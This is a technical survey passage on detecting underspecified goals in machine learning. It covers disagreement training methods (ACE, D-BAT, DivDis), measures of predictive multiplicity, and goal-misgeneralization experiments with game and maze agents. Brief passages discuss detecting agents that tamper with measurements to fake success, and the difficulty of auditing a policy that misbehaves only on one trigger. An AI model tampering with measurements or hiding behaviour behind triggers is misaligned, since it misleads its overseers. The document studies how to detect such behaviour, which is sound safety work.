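Neither penalty takes account of which inputs the two rules really differ on. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, present a method that demands disagreement only on the inputs where the models already differ most. (ACE stands for "Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation", and Armstrong and colleagues also used it to recover the two candidate rewards in CoinRun.)

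The user first sets a lower bound on the share of unlabelled inputs where the models should disagree. With two models and two classes, there are two ways to disagree, and by default each gets half of that share, or $k$ inputs. Let $T_{01}$ be the $k$ inputs with the highest values of $(1-p_1)p_2$, the probability that the first model answers 0 and the second answers 1. Let $T_{10}$ be the same for $p_1(1-p_2)$. The penalty is

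$$A_{\text{ACE}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{x \in T_{01}} \big[-\log(1-p_1(x)) - \log p_2(x)\big] + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{x \in T_{10}} \big[-\log p_1(x) - \log(1-p_2(x))\big].$$

In a hypothetical batch of four unlabelled photographs, with class 1 meaning "waterbird" and a lower bound of 0.5, each way of disagreeing gets a quarter of the batch, so $k = 1$.

| Photograph | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $(1-p_1)p_2$ | $p_1(1-p_2)$ |
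|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbird on water | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Land bird on water | 0.60 | 0.80 | **0.32** | 0.12 |
| Waterbird on land | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.14 | **0.39** |
| Land bird on land | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

ACE selects the land bird on water for $T_{01}$ and the waterbird on land for $T_{10}$. The first contributes $-\log 0.40 - \log 0.80 \approx 1.14$ to the penalty, and the second $-\log 0.55 - \log 0.70 \approx 0.95$. ACE adds the weighted penalty to the ordinary loss on a batch of labelled photographs and takes one gradient step.

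This step lowers $p_1$ and raises $p_2$ for the land bird on water, and does the reverse for the waterbird on land. Both models had called the land bird a waterbird, so a small difference in confidence begins to turn into a difference in the answer. The first model moves towards classifying the bird and the second towards classifying the background. The other two photographs do not contribute to the penalty, so the models can keep agreeing about them. ACE makes a new selection for the next batch. Daniels and colleagues also raise the lower bound gradually from zero during training, which limits the effect of the earliest selections.

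### The mix rate

The mix rate is the share of new inputs on which the candidate concepts, such as "waterbird" and "water background", give different answers. For two concepts $C_1$ and $C_2$,

$$m = P\big(C_1(x) \neq C_2(x)\big),$$

with $x$ drawn from the unlabelled data. In other words, $m$ is the share of distinguishing situations. If $m = 0$, none of these methods can separate the concepts.

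Each method also assumes something about $m$. Daniels and colleagues ask when the correct pair of concepts achieves the lowest possible penalty. For D-BAT, this happens only if $m = 1$, because any input on which the concepts agree adds to the penalty. For DivDis, the concepts must be statistically independent. If they hold for shares $a$ and $b$ of the inputs, this requires

$$m = a(1-b) + b(1-a).$$

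The required mix rate is 0.5 when each concept holds for half of the inputs and 0.18 when each holds for only 10%. ACE has a weaker requirement, that each way of disagreeing be at least as common as its lower bound. If the bound is too high, ACE has to force disagreement on inputs where the concepts agree.

Training can miss the right pair even when the condition is met, because other pairs may achieve the same penalty. It can also succeed when the condition is violated. D-BAT reached 94.8% on pictures that combined a digit with a coat or dress, although the mix rate there was about 0.5. A small $\alpha$ can help in such cases because it lets the second model disagree less in order to fit the labels.

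Still, the results generally fit the conditions when Daniels and colleagues varied the mix rate on six datasets. DivDis did best at a mix rate of 0.5 and D-BAT at 1. ACE with a bound of 0.1 beat the other methods at a mix rate of 0.1, and ACE with a bound of 0.5 beat them at mix rates of 0.5 and above but did poorly at lower rates.

The designers usually don't know the mix rate, since they don't know the second concept. Daniels and colleagues suggest running ACE with a range of bounds and choosing the highest one that does not noticeably worsen the loss on held-out data. This worked very well on artificial datasets and moderately well on more realistic ones. But they knew the true mix rates when they chose the threshold for "noticeably", so the method may not work as well on new problems.

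### A two-dimensional example

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses points in a square to show how the mix rate matters. Each point has coordinates $x_1$ and $x_2$ between $-1$ and 1. The true rule assigns class 1 if $x_1 > 0$, and the shortcut assigns class 1 if $x_2 < 0$. All the labelled points lie in the top-left and bottom-right quarters, where the two rules agree. Every model separates the classes with a straight line through the centre, and the first model has already learned the shortcut.

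Suppose all the unlabelled points lie in the other two quarters. The shortcut is wrong about every one of them, so the mix rate is 1. D-BAT needs a second line that disagrees with the shortcut everywhere in these quarters. Only the true rule and the exact reverse of the shortcut do this, and the reverse gets every labelled point wrong, so D-BAT finds the true rule.

DivDis trains models to disagree on only half of the unlabelled points. It learns the diagonal rule $x_1 > x_2$, which fits all the labelled points but gets half of the unlabelled ones wrong. The proof uses a version that trains the models one after another.

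If the unlabelled points are instead spread evenly over the whole square, the shortcut is right half the time and the mix rate is 0.5. The true rule disagrees with the shortcut on half of the points, so DivDis finds it. D-BAT still rewards disagreement everywhere, including in the quarters that contain the labelled points. In the proof, where all the models are completely certain, any agreement incurs an infinite penalty, so D-BAT selects the reversed shortcut even though it gets every labelled point wrong. This model would fail any reasonable tolerance, so designers who check accuracy would at least know that the search had failed.

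For mix rates between 0.5 and 1, the line that DivDis finds is tilted away from the true boundary by an angle of

$$\arctan\frac{2m-1}{m}.$$

The tilted line misclassifies a share $m - \tfrac{1}{2}$ of the unlabelled points. At $m = 0.75$, the tilt is about 34 degrees and the error is 25%. The accuracy check can't detect this error because the line still fits every labelled point.

### Sensitivity to data and architecture

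Benoit and colleagues found the same pattern in pictures that combined a digit with a car or truck. D-BAT did best when the digit always pointed to the wrong vehicle, and DivDis did best when it did so half the time. With less favourable mixes, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points, and neither adjusting $\alpha$ nor adding models restored it.

Accuracy also depended on the network's architecture and pretraining. On Waterbirds-CC and on a dataset of 65 kinds of object, the second-best combination was 10 to 20 points less accurate than the best. No combination was best on both datasets, and a network's accuracy on a standard image benchmark was a poor predictor of its accuracy on these datasets.

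The best architecture can even depend on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues kept the training data fixed and ran D-BAT with two sets of unlabelled pictures, each built to favour one of two architectures. With one set, a simple fully connected network reached 89.2% accuracy and a ResNet-18, a common image network, reached 56.7%. With the other, the fully connected network reached 55.4% and the ResNet-18 reached 77.0%. Someone who tried only one combination of architecture and unlabelled data could easily miss the alternative rule.

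Training more models did not solve this. With the second-best network on Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT's worst-group accuracy was 57.1% whether it used two, three, four or five models. DivDis stayed around 50%, and its performance fell with much larger numbers of heads, such as 64. Lee and colleagues had found that 20 heads could cover the full range of straight lines that fit a two-dimensional dataset, but a neural network can represent far more rules. For 100 new inputs with two possible answers each, there are about $10^{30}$ possible sets of answers.

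Benoit and colleagues also prove that a large set of models can be diverse without containing a good one. For example, if the right answer is yes for both of two new inputs, three models could answer no–no, no–yes and yes–no. Any two of them agree on at most one input, so the set is diverse by the method's standard, but no model gets more than half right. Finding the intended rule therefore also depends on what the network learns easily. This limits what we can conclude from a failed search, because the missing rule may just be hard for this network to learn.

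### Results on birds and falsified measurements

Daniels and colleagues also tested the methods on the original Waterbirds dataset, where a few training photographs do have mismatched backgrounds. They trained both heads on the bird labels alone, then used test labels to decide which head counted as the bird classifier and which as the background classifier. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Bird accuracy | Background accuracy | Worst-group bird accuracy |
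|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 68.7 | 33.1 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 |
| ACE, lower bound 0.1 | 88.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 |
| ACE, lower bound 0.5 | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 |

The difference in worst-group accuracy between DivDis and the better version of ACE is small compared with the variation between runs, which was about 8 points for DivDis. Background accuracy is more informative about undetermined goals because it shows whether the second head found a clean version of the alternative rule, and ACE led on this measure by almost 18 points. As with the occasional misplaced coin, though, a pure background classifier counts as equally accurate only if the tolerance covers the few mismatched training photographs.

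If the only aim is a better bird classifier, those few exceptions, the pictures that break the shortcut, are useful in themselves. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, applies a fixed disturbance to each training picture and checks whether the trained network changes its answer. It does so far more often on the exceptions. Giving them more weight in training raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%. The baselines differ, so this figure isn't directly comparable with those in the table, but the result suggests that disagreement training is most valuable when the data contain no exceptions.

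In ACE's other test, a language model had to judge whether an outcome was really good when an agent might have tampered with the measurements of it. In the trusted training data, "the outcome is good" and "all the measurements look good" always coincided. In the untrusted data, about 10% of cases were fake successes, where the measurements looked good but the outcome was bad. Agents tampered only when the outcome was bad, so the two concepts could differ only in these cases. The intended head therefore had to be the one that answered "no" when the heads disagreed, which identified it without any new labels.

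Daniels and colleagues scored each method by the chance that it ranked a random real success above a random fake one. The best method on both tasks was a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's internal activations as input. They trained it to recognize untrusted cases whose measurements contradicted one another, and it scored 0.985 on the first task and 0.961 on the second. ACE scored within 0.01 of the probe on the first task. On the second, it scored lower than the probe but much higher than the simpler baselines. It beat DivDis on both tasks. ACE used no measurements from the untrusted data, so it might still work against an agent that never leaves contradictory measurements, but this experiment didn't test such an agent.

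### Interpreting forced disagreement

A disagreeing pair shows that the labelled data don't determine the behaviour, but not that ordinary training would ever produce the second model, because the extra penalty changes the training procedure. The second model can still be useful. On Waterbirds-CC, for example, ordinary training learned to rely on the background and missed the intended rule. Designers can compare their own model with both members of the pair on the inputs where the two differ.

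The amount of disagreement is also hard to interpret, since it depends partly on the chosen penalty. D-BAT encourages disagreement on every unlabelled input, DivDis on about half of them when the classes are balanced, and ACE on at least the share the user requested. If two DivDis heads disagree on 50% of inputs, it therefore does not follow that the training data leave the answer undetermined for half of all new cases.

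The second model may also disagree for an irrelevant reason. Daniels and colleagues warn that models can do well on the labelled data and still differ over unrelated features. In the measurement task, for example, the untrusted cases were also harder, so the heads could disagree about difficulty instead of tampering. Pagliardini and colleagues describe a similar failure, in which a model learns to tell the unlabelled data apart from the training data because that is easier than learning a new feature. Suppose the unlabelled CoinRun levels have a new background colour. A second agent could run right when it sees the old colour and stand still when it sees the new one. It would have a perfect training score and disagree with the first agent on every new level, but the designers would learn nothing about coins from the disagreement.

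Unlabelled inputs that look like the training data except for the features in question make this less likely. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues, 2024) notes that the existing approach needs a supplied set of out-of-distribution inputs and a lot of computation. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) even makes use of how easily models can disagree on unfamiliar data. A better sign of an undetermined goal than disagreement alone is that the second model follows a recognizable rule on new inputs not used in its training. For example, an agent that fetches the coin on unfamiliar levels of any colour has probably learned something about coins.

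## Choosing test situations and measuring the spread

Equally accurate models reveal an undetermined goal only on inputs where the candidate goals require different behaviour. The spread also depends on the measure used, and can be 14%, 20% or 30% for the same five models on the same ten inputs.

### Finding distinguishing situations

The most direct method is to list the features that coincide in training and build inputs that separate them one at a time. In CoinRun, the coin coincides with the end wall and with the direction of travel. Moving the coin separates it from both. Langosco and colleagues also used a wall that the agent could pass through, which separates the wall from the direction of travel.

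*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) includes many such tests for agents trained to reach a yellow line in a maze. When the maze contains a yellow gem and a line of another colour, the agent can go for the familiar colour or the familiar shape, but not both. Two lines of different colours test colour alone. As a control, some black mazes contain a black gem, so the agent sees only a yellow line or no object. Another test pairs a white gem with red, yellow and white lines, which match one, two and three of the gem's colour channels.

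A list of features to test includes only those somebody thought of, and people could easily leave out that last test because they see colours while the network receives three channels of numbers.

Separating features one at a time can also miss rules that depend on several at once. Suppose four cues always occur together in training. One agent acts when at least two cues are present, and another when at least three are. If one cue differs from the rest, either one or three cues are present, and the agents do the same thing. They differ only when exactly two are present. Testing every combination solves this, but the number of combinations doubles with each added cue.

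Unlabelled data from deployment can contain combinations that nobody anticipated, in realistic proportions. But the data may not exist before deployment, and it may lack rare situations. If one input in 10,000 is a distinguishing situation, a random sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. Recordings of an agent are also limited to the situations that agent got into.

Designers can also search for the inputs on which the models differ most. They can rank a large pool of candidates by disagreement, as Lee and colleagues did when deciding which labels to request, or generate new inputs that maximize it. Such a search can find differences that nobody listed and that random sampling would miss. It can't find a goal that no model in the sample has learned, and an unrestricted search over images will tend to produce strange pixel patterns that have little to do with goals. The disagreement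 rate on inputs found this way can't be used to estimate the rate in deployment, because the search selects for disagreement.

How well a search works depends on how many situations the models differ in. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard*, analyse an environment that sends the agent down one of $M$ branches at random. Every policy earns full reward, and policy $i$ takes an unusual action only on branch $i$. An auditor can look up the agent's action in any state and must work out which policy it follows. After $n$ lookups, the chance of success is at most $(n+1)/M$, so with 1,000 branches, a 95% chance takes at least 949 lookups. The number of policies alone doesn't make this hard, since ten lookups would be enough to pick one policy out of 1,024 if each lookup ruled out half of those remaining. A model that misbehaves only in response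 to one specific trigger is close to the branching case, whereas an agent that seeks the coin and one that goes right differ on a large share of levels with a displaced coin.

### The baseline on ordinary inputs

Equally accurate models can disagree on ordinary inputs at up to about twice their error rate, so 8% disagreement on new inputs may not be unusual for models with 5% error. But that 8% is striking if the same models disagree on only 0.5% of held-out inputs that resemble the training data.

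The training inputs are a poor baseline because large networks often fit them almost perfectly and hardly disagree on them. The data used to select sufficiently accurate models are not ideal either. Models that were lucky on those data also disagree less on them, which exaggerates the rise in disagreement on new inputs. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026), which studies forecasting models, avoids this by selecting models on one dataset and computing every measure of disagreement on another.

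Even a real rise in disagreement may only reflect harder inputs. *Beyond Top-Class Agreement* (Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick, 2023) compared 19 image classifiers in pairs, on ordinary pictures and on pictures with artificial fog. Pairs that disagreed more on the ordinary pictures also disagreed more on the foggy ones, and the relationship was roughly linear, although nobody had designed the fog to separate goals.

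A second baseline helps here, using inputs that are just as unfamiliar but for which the candidate goals still call for the same behavior. Suppose CoinRun agents choose different moves in 2% of states on held-out levels, 6% on levels with new scenery and the coin at the end, and 30% on levels with new scenery and the coin elsewhere. The scenery then accounts for about 4 percentage points of the rise and the coin's position for about 24.

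Measures of disagreement between models need a margin of error. Ten models form 45 pairs, but the pairs are not independent measurements, because each model appears in nine of them. Resampling whole models therefore gives a more accurate margin than resampling pairs.

### Ambiguity, discrepancy and pairwise disagreement

Marx and colleagues define two measures relative to the reference model. Ambiguity is the share of inputs on which at least one model in the set $\mathcal{R}$ contradicts the reference. Discrepancy is the largest share on which any single model does. For inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$,

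$$\text{ambiguity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{f \in \mathcal{R}} \mathbb{1}[f(x_i) \neq f_0(x_i)], \qquad \text{discrepancy} = \max_{f \in \mathcal{R}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[f(x_i) \neq f_0(x_i)],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The formulas differ only in the order of the maximum and the average. Ambiguity can use a different model for each input, while discrepancy has to use one model for all of them.

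Mean pairwise disagreement needs no reference. It is the share of inputs on which two models differ, averaged over all pairs. (Heilmann and colleagues use a version with twice the probability that two models differ on an input, so an even split in a large set scores 1.)

Suppose a reference model and four other models, A to D, each answer the same ten yes-or-no questions. A's answers differ from the reference model's on questions 1 and 2, B's on questions 2 and 3, C's only on question 2, and D's on none.

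| Input | Reference | A | B | C | D | Pairs that disagree |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|---:|
| 1 | no | **yes** | no | no | no | 4 |
| 2 | no | **yes** | **yes** | **yes** | no | 6 |
| 3 | no | no | **yes** | no | no | 4 |
| 4–10 | no | no | no | no | no | 0 |

On three of the ten inputs, at least one model disagrees with the reference, so ambiguity is 30%. The model that disagrees with the reference most often does so on two inputs, so discrepancy is 20%. The five models form ten pairs, which gives 100 comparisons over the ten inputs. The paired models disagree in 14 of these, so mean pairwise disagreement is 14%.

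Discrepancy depends on which model is the reference. If C were the reference, discrepancy would fall to 10%, because no other model differs from C on more than one input. Ambiguity would still be 30%, since it is the share of inputs on which the models are not unanimous.

The gap between ambiguity and discrepancy can be much larger. Marx and colleagues give an example with 100 points and four linear classifiers that each classify 75 of them correctly, the most possible with a linear classifier. Any two differ on 50 points, so discrepancy is 50%, but ambiguity is 100%. The 17% they reported for the COMPAS data was the discrepancy, and the ambiguity at the same tolerance was 44%.

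Ambiguity and discrepancy can rank datasets differently. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), a rearrest dataset had the highest discrepancy, while an apnea dataset had the highest ambiguity. Both measures changed considerably with the performance score used to define the set of models.

Discrepancy is usually the better sign of an undetermined goal, because a single model with a different goal should contradict the reference in many of the situations that distinguish the goals. High ambiguity can come from isolated mistakes spread across many models. If each model contradicts the reference on a random 1% of inputs, ambiguity is about 10% with ten models and 63% with a hundred, while mean pairwise disagreement stays near 2%. Adding models never lowers ambiguity, so comparing it between sets of different sizes is misleading.

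Frohnapfel and colleagues also propose measuring how common the minority answer is. The conflict ratio of an input is the share of models that give the less popular of two answers. In the example above, it is 0.4 for input 2 and 0.2 for inputs 1 and 3. Their $\delta$-ambiguity is the share of inputs with a conflict ratio above $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.3$, only input 2 counts, so the $\delta$-ambiguity is 10%. A threshold like this filters out isolated mistakes, but it would also filter out the one agent in 500 with an unusual goal.

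Averages over all inputs can hide where the disagreement is. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* reports that ambiguity in rearrest prediction was 39% for African Americans, 49% for Caucasians and 98% for Hispanics. In a search for undetermined goals, the natural way to group inputs is by their combination of features, such as levels with the coin on the agent's route and levels with the coin off it.

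### Rashomon capacity and differences in confidence

The measures above reduce each model's output to a single answer, which can exaggerate or hide differences. If one model gives "yes" a probability of 49% and another gives it 51%, their answers conflict even though the models hardly differ. Schirmer and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which two models count as agreeing because they share a top answer, even though one gives it a probability of 99% and the other only 20%.

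Hsu and Calmon (2022), in *Rashomon Capacity*, measure the spread of the probabilities themselves. They use KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \log_2 \frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

Let $p_i$ be the probabilities that model $i$ assigns to the possible answers for one input. Give each model a weight $w_i$, with weights that add up to 1, and let $\bar{p}_w$ be the weighted average of the distributions. The Rashomon capacity of the input is the average divergence from $\bar{p}_w$, under the weights that make it largest:

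$$C = \max_{w} \sum_i w_i\, D(p_i \,\|\, \bar{p}_w).$$

With $K$ possible answers, $C$ runs from 0 bits, when all the models give the same probabilities, to $\log_2 K$ bits, when every answer gets 100% from some model. Hsu and Calmon report $2^C$, which runs from 1 to $K$ and is roughly the number of competing answers.

Consider input 2 in the example, and suppose each model is fully certain of its answer. If the models that answer "yes" have a total weight of $w$, the average distribution gives "yes" a probability of $w$, and the average divergence is

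$$w \log_2 \frac{1}{w} + (1-w)\log_2\frac{1}{1-w}.$$

This is largest at $w = \tfrac{1}{2}$, where it equals one bit. The weights can be chosen freely, so the actual split of three models to two doesn't affect the result. Inputs 1 and 3, with a split of four to one, also have a capacity of one bit, and so would an input on which only one model in 500 disagreed. Capacity can therefore be used to detect that an alternative exists, but not to measure how common it is.

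Giving every model the same weight restores that information. The formula then gives 0.97 bits for input 2, 0.72 for inputs 1 and 3, and 0.02 when one model in 500 disagrees with the rest. This version is the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

Capacity is suitably small for near-ties. When two models give "yes" probabilities of 49% and 51%, it is about 0.0003 bits. But Hsu and Calmon caution that it can look small even when models differ a lot. For probabilities of 85% and 10%, it is only about 0.46 bits.

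Capacity is also practical to estimate, because for each input, some group of at most $K$ models has the same capacity as the whole set. One can search for the model most confident in each answer instead of sampling hundreds of models. In Hsu and Calmon's experiments, this search found higher capacities than retraining 100 networks did.

Measures that use probabilities can be more sensitive. Schirmer and colleagues used disagreement between classifiers to tell corrupted pictures from ordinary ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect separation. On the most heavily corrupted version of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, disagreement about the top answer scored 79.5, while the Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, scored 83.5. However, the confidence of individual models scored 82.9, so most of that signal did not require a second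 model. Two models that follow the same rule can also differ in confidence. Both kinds of measure are therefore worth reporting, as Hsu and Calmon recommend.

### Agreement over the data and over the input space

Any average depends on which inputs go into it. Santos, van der Putten and colleagues (2026), in *Rashomon Alignment*, define the agreement between models $A$ and $B$ as

$$\theta_Q(A, B) = P_{x \sim Q}\big(A(x) = B(x)\big)$$

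and consider two choices of $Q$. For distributional agreement, $Q$ is the distribution of the data. For geometric agreement, $Q$ is uniform over the whole input space, so every region counts in proportion to its size.

Suppose two models agree everywhere in one region and nowhere else. If 98% of the data fall in that region, distributional agreement is 98%. If the region makes up 40% of the input space, geometric agreement is 40%. If the data then shift so that only half fall in the region, distributional agreement drops to 50% even though neither model has changed, while geometric agreement stays at 40%.

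In one of the paper's examples, two classifiers of different types each had 94% accuracy but agreed on only 45% of the input space. Two models this accurate must agree on at least 88% of the test data, so the test data revealed little of this disagreement. Santos and colleagues also compared full and heavily pruned decision trees on 92 datasets. Several pairs agreed on more than 80% of the test data but on less than 30% of the input space. However, the median difference in accuracy was about 15 points, so most of these pairs would not belong to the same Rashomon set under any reasonable tolerance.

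High geometric agreement can also be misleading. Another pair of models agreed on 95% of the space but differed by 12 points in accuracy, because many test points fell in the thin bands where the models disagreed.

A uniform sample makes sense for a few numerical features, but a uniform sample of possible photographs would be almost all random static. A game's designers can instead sample uniformly from the settings that generate its levels, such as the position of the coin. Positions that never occurred in training are then as likely to be sampled as the usual one.

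### Measuring agents

Single moves are rarely the right thing to compare between agents, because two agents can take different routes to the same coin, and one different early move can put them in different situations from then on.

One solution is to offer the agent a choice and record what it reaches. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* tests maze agents on all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects in four colours and six shapes. It runs each agent for 100 episodes per pair and records how often the agent reaches each object first and how often it reaches neither within 200 steps. Recording "neither" prevents an agent that got lost from appearing to have a preference.

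They then check whether the choices are consistent. Each object gets a score $s$, and the model of the agent's choices is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}.$$

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. So 24 numbers summarize an agent's choices in 276 environments fairly well, and designers can compare these numbers across seeds.

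They can also compare the three outcomes directly. The paper uses KL divergence to measure the gap between predicted and observed choices, and the same calculation can compare two agents. But KL divergence becomes infinite if one agent produces an outcome that the other never does, which can easily happen in 100 episodes, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence is safer.

When a test can't offer agents a simple choice, designers can compare their trajectories, the sequences of states and actions in each episode. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, point out that in an environment with randomness, the same policy may succeed in one episode and fail in the next. If a policy gets the coin 60% of the time, two runs of it will have different outcomes 48% of the time. A fair comparison therefore requires many episodes and a baseline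 for how much each agent's own trajectories vary between episodes.

Gross and colleagues examine every state a policy can reach instead of sampling. Their software starts from the initial state, looks up the policy's action, adds every state that could follow, and repeats this until no new states appear. If two policies produce the same states and transition probabilities, they behave identically in that environment. The method needs a complete model of the environment, and it shows whether two policies match but not how much they differ.

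State–action occupancy gives a graded comparison. Shihab and colleagues define it for a policy $\pi$ as

$$d^{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a),$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $\gamma$, which is less than 1, gives later steps less weight. This is the share of weighted time that the agent spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. The distance between two policies is half the sum of the absolute differences in their occupancies, known as the total variation distance. If two agents act alike until they reach the coin and spend the remaining 40% of their weighted time in entirely different states, the distance is 0.4.

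*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses chi-squared divergence instead, which is much more sensitive to rare behaviour. If an agent spends 1% of its time in a state where the reference spends 0.01%, the difference adds about 1 to the chi-squared divergence but only 0.005 to the total variation distance.

*Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) proves that two policies with the same occupancy visit the same states and choose actions with the same probabilities in those states. But occupancy contains no information about states the policies never visit, so designers have to compute it on the distinguishing levels.

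Occupancy also ignores how similar two states are. Fu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information*, consider routes across a small grid. A route along the top edge that shares no squares with two others counts as equally far from both, even if only one of them stays near the top. Comparing actions alone can pick up differences that don't matter. In a football simulation, an idle player who makes random moves far from the ball produces a large difference without affecting the game.

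Fu and colleagues therefore include the distance between states in their measure, which brings it closer to how people judge routes. Distance in squares can mislead when the question is about goals, because by that measure stopping just short of the coin is almost the same as collecting it.

If designers suspect agents of pursuing a particular goal, they can score the agents on it directly. In their cheese maze, Abdel Sadek and colleagues recorded both the true reward and a second reward, never used in training, for reaching the corner. In another game, agents collect keys to open chests. The unintended goal there was hard to express as a reward, so the researchers counted the keys each agent was carrying. The distinguishing levels had at most three chests within reach, so an agent with more than three keys was probably putting too much weight on collecting them.

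## Telling a different goal from lost skill or noise

When two equally accurate agents behave differently in a new situation, they may have different goals, one may have lost its skill there, or the difference may be due to chance. An agent that moves at random will often miss a displaced coin, and so will one that runs competently to the wall.

The baseline described earlier provides a basic check on skill by testing the agent on unfamiliar levels where the candidate goals still require the same behaviour, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues call non-distinguishing levels. A low reward on these levels indicates lost skill. If an agent does well on them but badly on distinguishing levels, a different goal becomes the more likely explanation.

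### A choice between a gem and a line

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem. The agent seemed to have learned to seek yellow things.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek give a reason to doubt this in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. The game shrinks each picture from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before passing it to the agent. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking erased the line about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time, so in many trials the agent probably had no red line to choose.

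Ramanauskas and Şimşek therefore built a simpler version. The maze is always 5 × 5 squares, so both objects stay visible. It has no dead ends, so the agent can always reach one object without crossing the other. The objects have pure colours, and reaching either one ends the episode. These changes cut the training time per agent from about 40 hours to 40 minutes. They trained 100 agents that differed only in their seed and tested each on the same 1,000 new levels.

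The measure of skill is the average number of steps an agent takes to reach either object. A trained agent needs about 4 steps and a random one about 96. Since both objects end the episode, this measure does not depend on which one the agent prefers. The average can mislead if an agent is excellent on some levels and stuck on others, though this rarely happened. For example, an agent that reaches an object in 4 steps on 60% of levels and hits the 500-step limit on the rest averages about 200 steps, which is worse than random.

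The measure of preference is the share of levels on which the agent reaches a given object first. Even an agent that pursues only the gem will sometimes step on the line on its way. To find out how often, Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested an agent with a yellow line and an invisible object. It stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time, so they count 80% as a full preference.

Langosco and colleagues had made a similar comparison in CoinRun, using an invisible coin. Their agents missed the visible coin less often than an agent that could not see it would have, so they did not ignore the coin completely.

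The two measures have to be read together:

| Average steps | Gem reached first | Likely interpretation |
|---:|---:|---|
| about 4 | about 80% | skilled, heads for the gem |
| about 4 | about 20% | skilled, heads for the line |
| about 4 | about 50% | skilled, no preference |
| about 96 | about 50% | lost skill |

### The result depends on the colour of the line

Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, most of the 100 agents kept their skill and strongly preferred the gem, while several had no preference. From this test alone, one would probably conclude that this training procedure nearly always produces agents that follow colour.

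But when Ramanauskas and Şimşek made the line green, many of the same agents now preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Most were still skilled. With a blue line, some agents lost skill.

The explanation seems to be that the agents receive each picture as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line using the red channel, the green channel, or both. Nothing in the training favours one of these over the others. A green line on a black background does not appear in the red channel, so an agent that relies on that channel sees only the gem and goes to it. An agent that relies on the green channel sees both objects and, judging by the results, tends to choose the line.

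This account predicts a similar split for the red line, but the split did not appear at first. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the cause was the textured backgrounds, whose colours are unevenly spread over the three channels. When they trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines were much more alike.

They then offered these agents a red line and a green line. Roughly equal numbers preferred each, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that the agents used both channels. An agent's choice in this test also partly predicted whether it would prefer a yellow gem to a red line, accounting for 56% of the variation between agents.

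Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel contains information about the goal. They expected these agents to generalize alike because there was no choice of channel. But when offered a yellow line and a red gem, the agents split roughly evenly between the two, and the paper has no explanation.

### Preferring one object or failing to see the other

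An agent that uses only the green channel may pass a red line on its way to a yellow gem because it can't see the line, rather than because it prefers colour to shape. The skill measure can't detect this, because the agent still reaches the gem in about 4 steps. The preference measure can't either. The 80% ceiling comes from a test with an invisible object, so an agent that can't see the line gets the same score as one that sees it and prefers the gem.

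A better test is to present the red line alone. If the agent goes straight to it then but passes it when there is a gem, the agent really does prefer the gem. If it doesn't go to the line even when the line is alone, it may not see the line, or it may see it but not treat it as a goal. Reaching a target in fewer steps than a random agent does not prove that an agent can see it. In mazes where both objects were invisible, some agents reached one in 38 steps on average, compared with 96 for a random agent, so they must have had some way of searching.

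Agents trained on a red line scored above the ceiling when the other object was a blue or green line, reaching the red line first more than 80% of the time. They apparently steered around the other line, which Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest they may have mistaken for a wall.

### Outliers among 512 agents

To look for rare behaviour, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background. A white line is bright in all three colour channels, so agents can learn the task in more ways. They gave each agent 11 different choices between two objects, with 1,000 levels per choice.

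Only one agent, number 439, strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly skilled. Chance variation in the test levels can't explain this preference, because with 1,000 levels the standard error is at most 1.6 percentage points, far smaller than the gap between no preference and a strong one.

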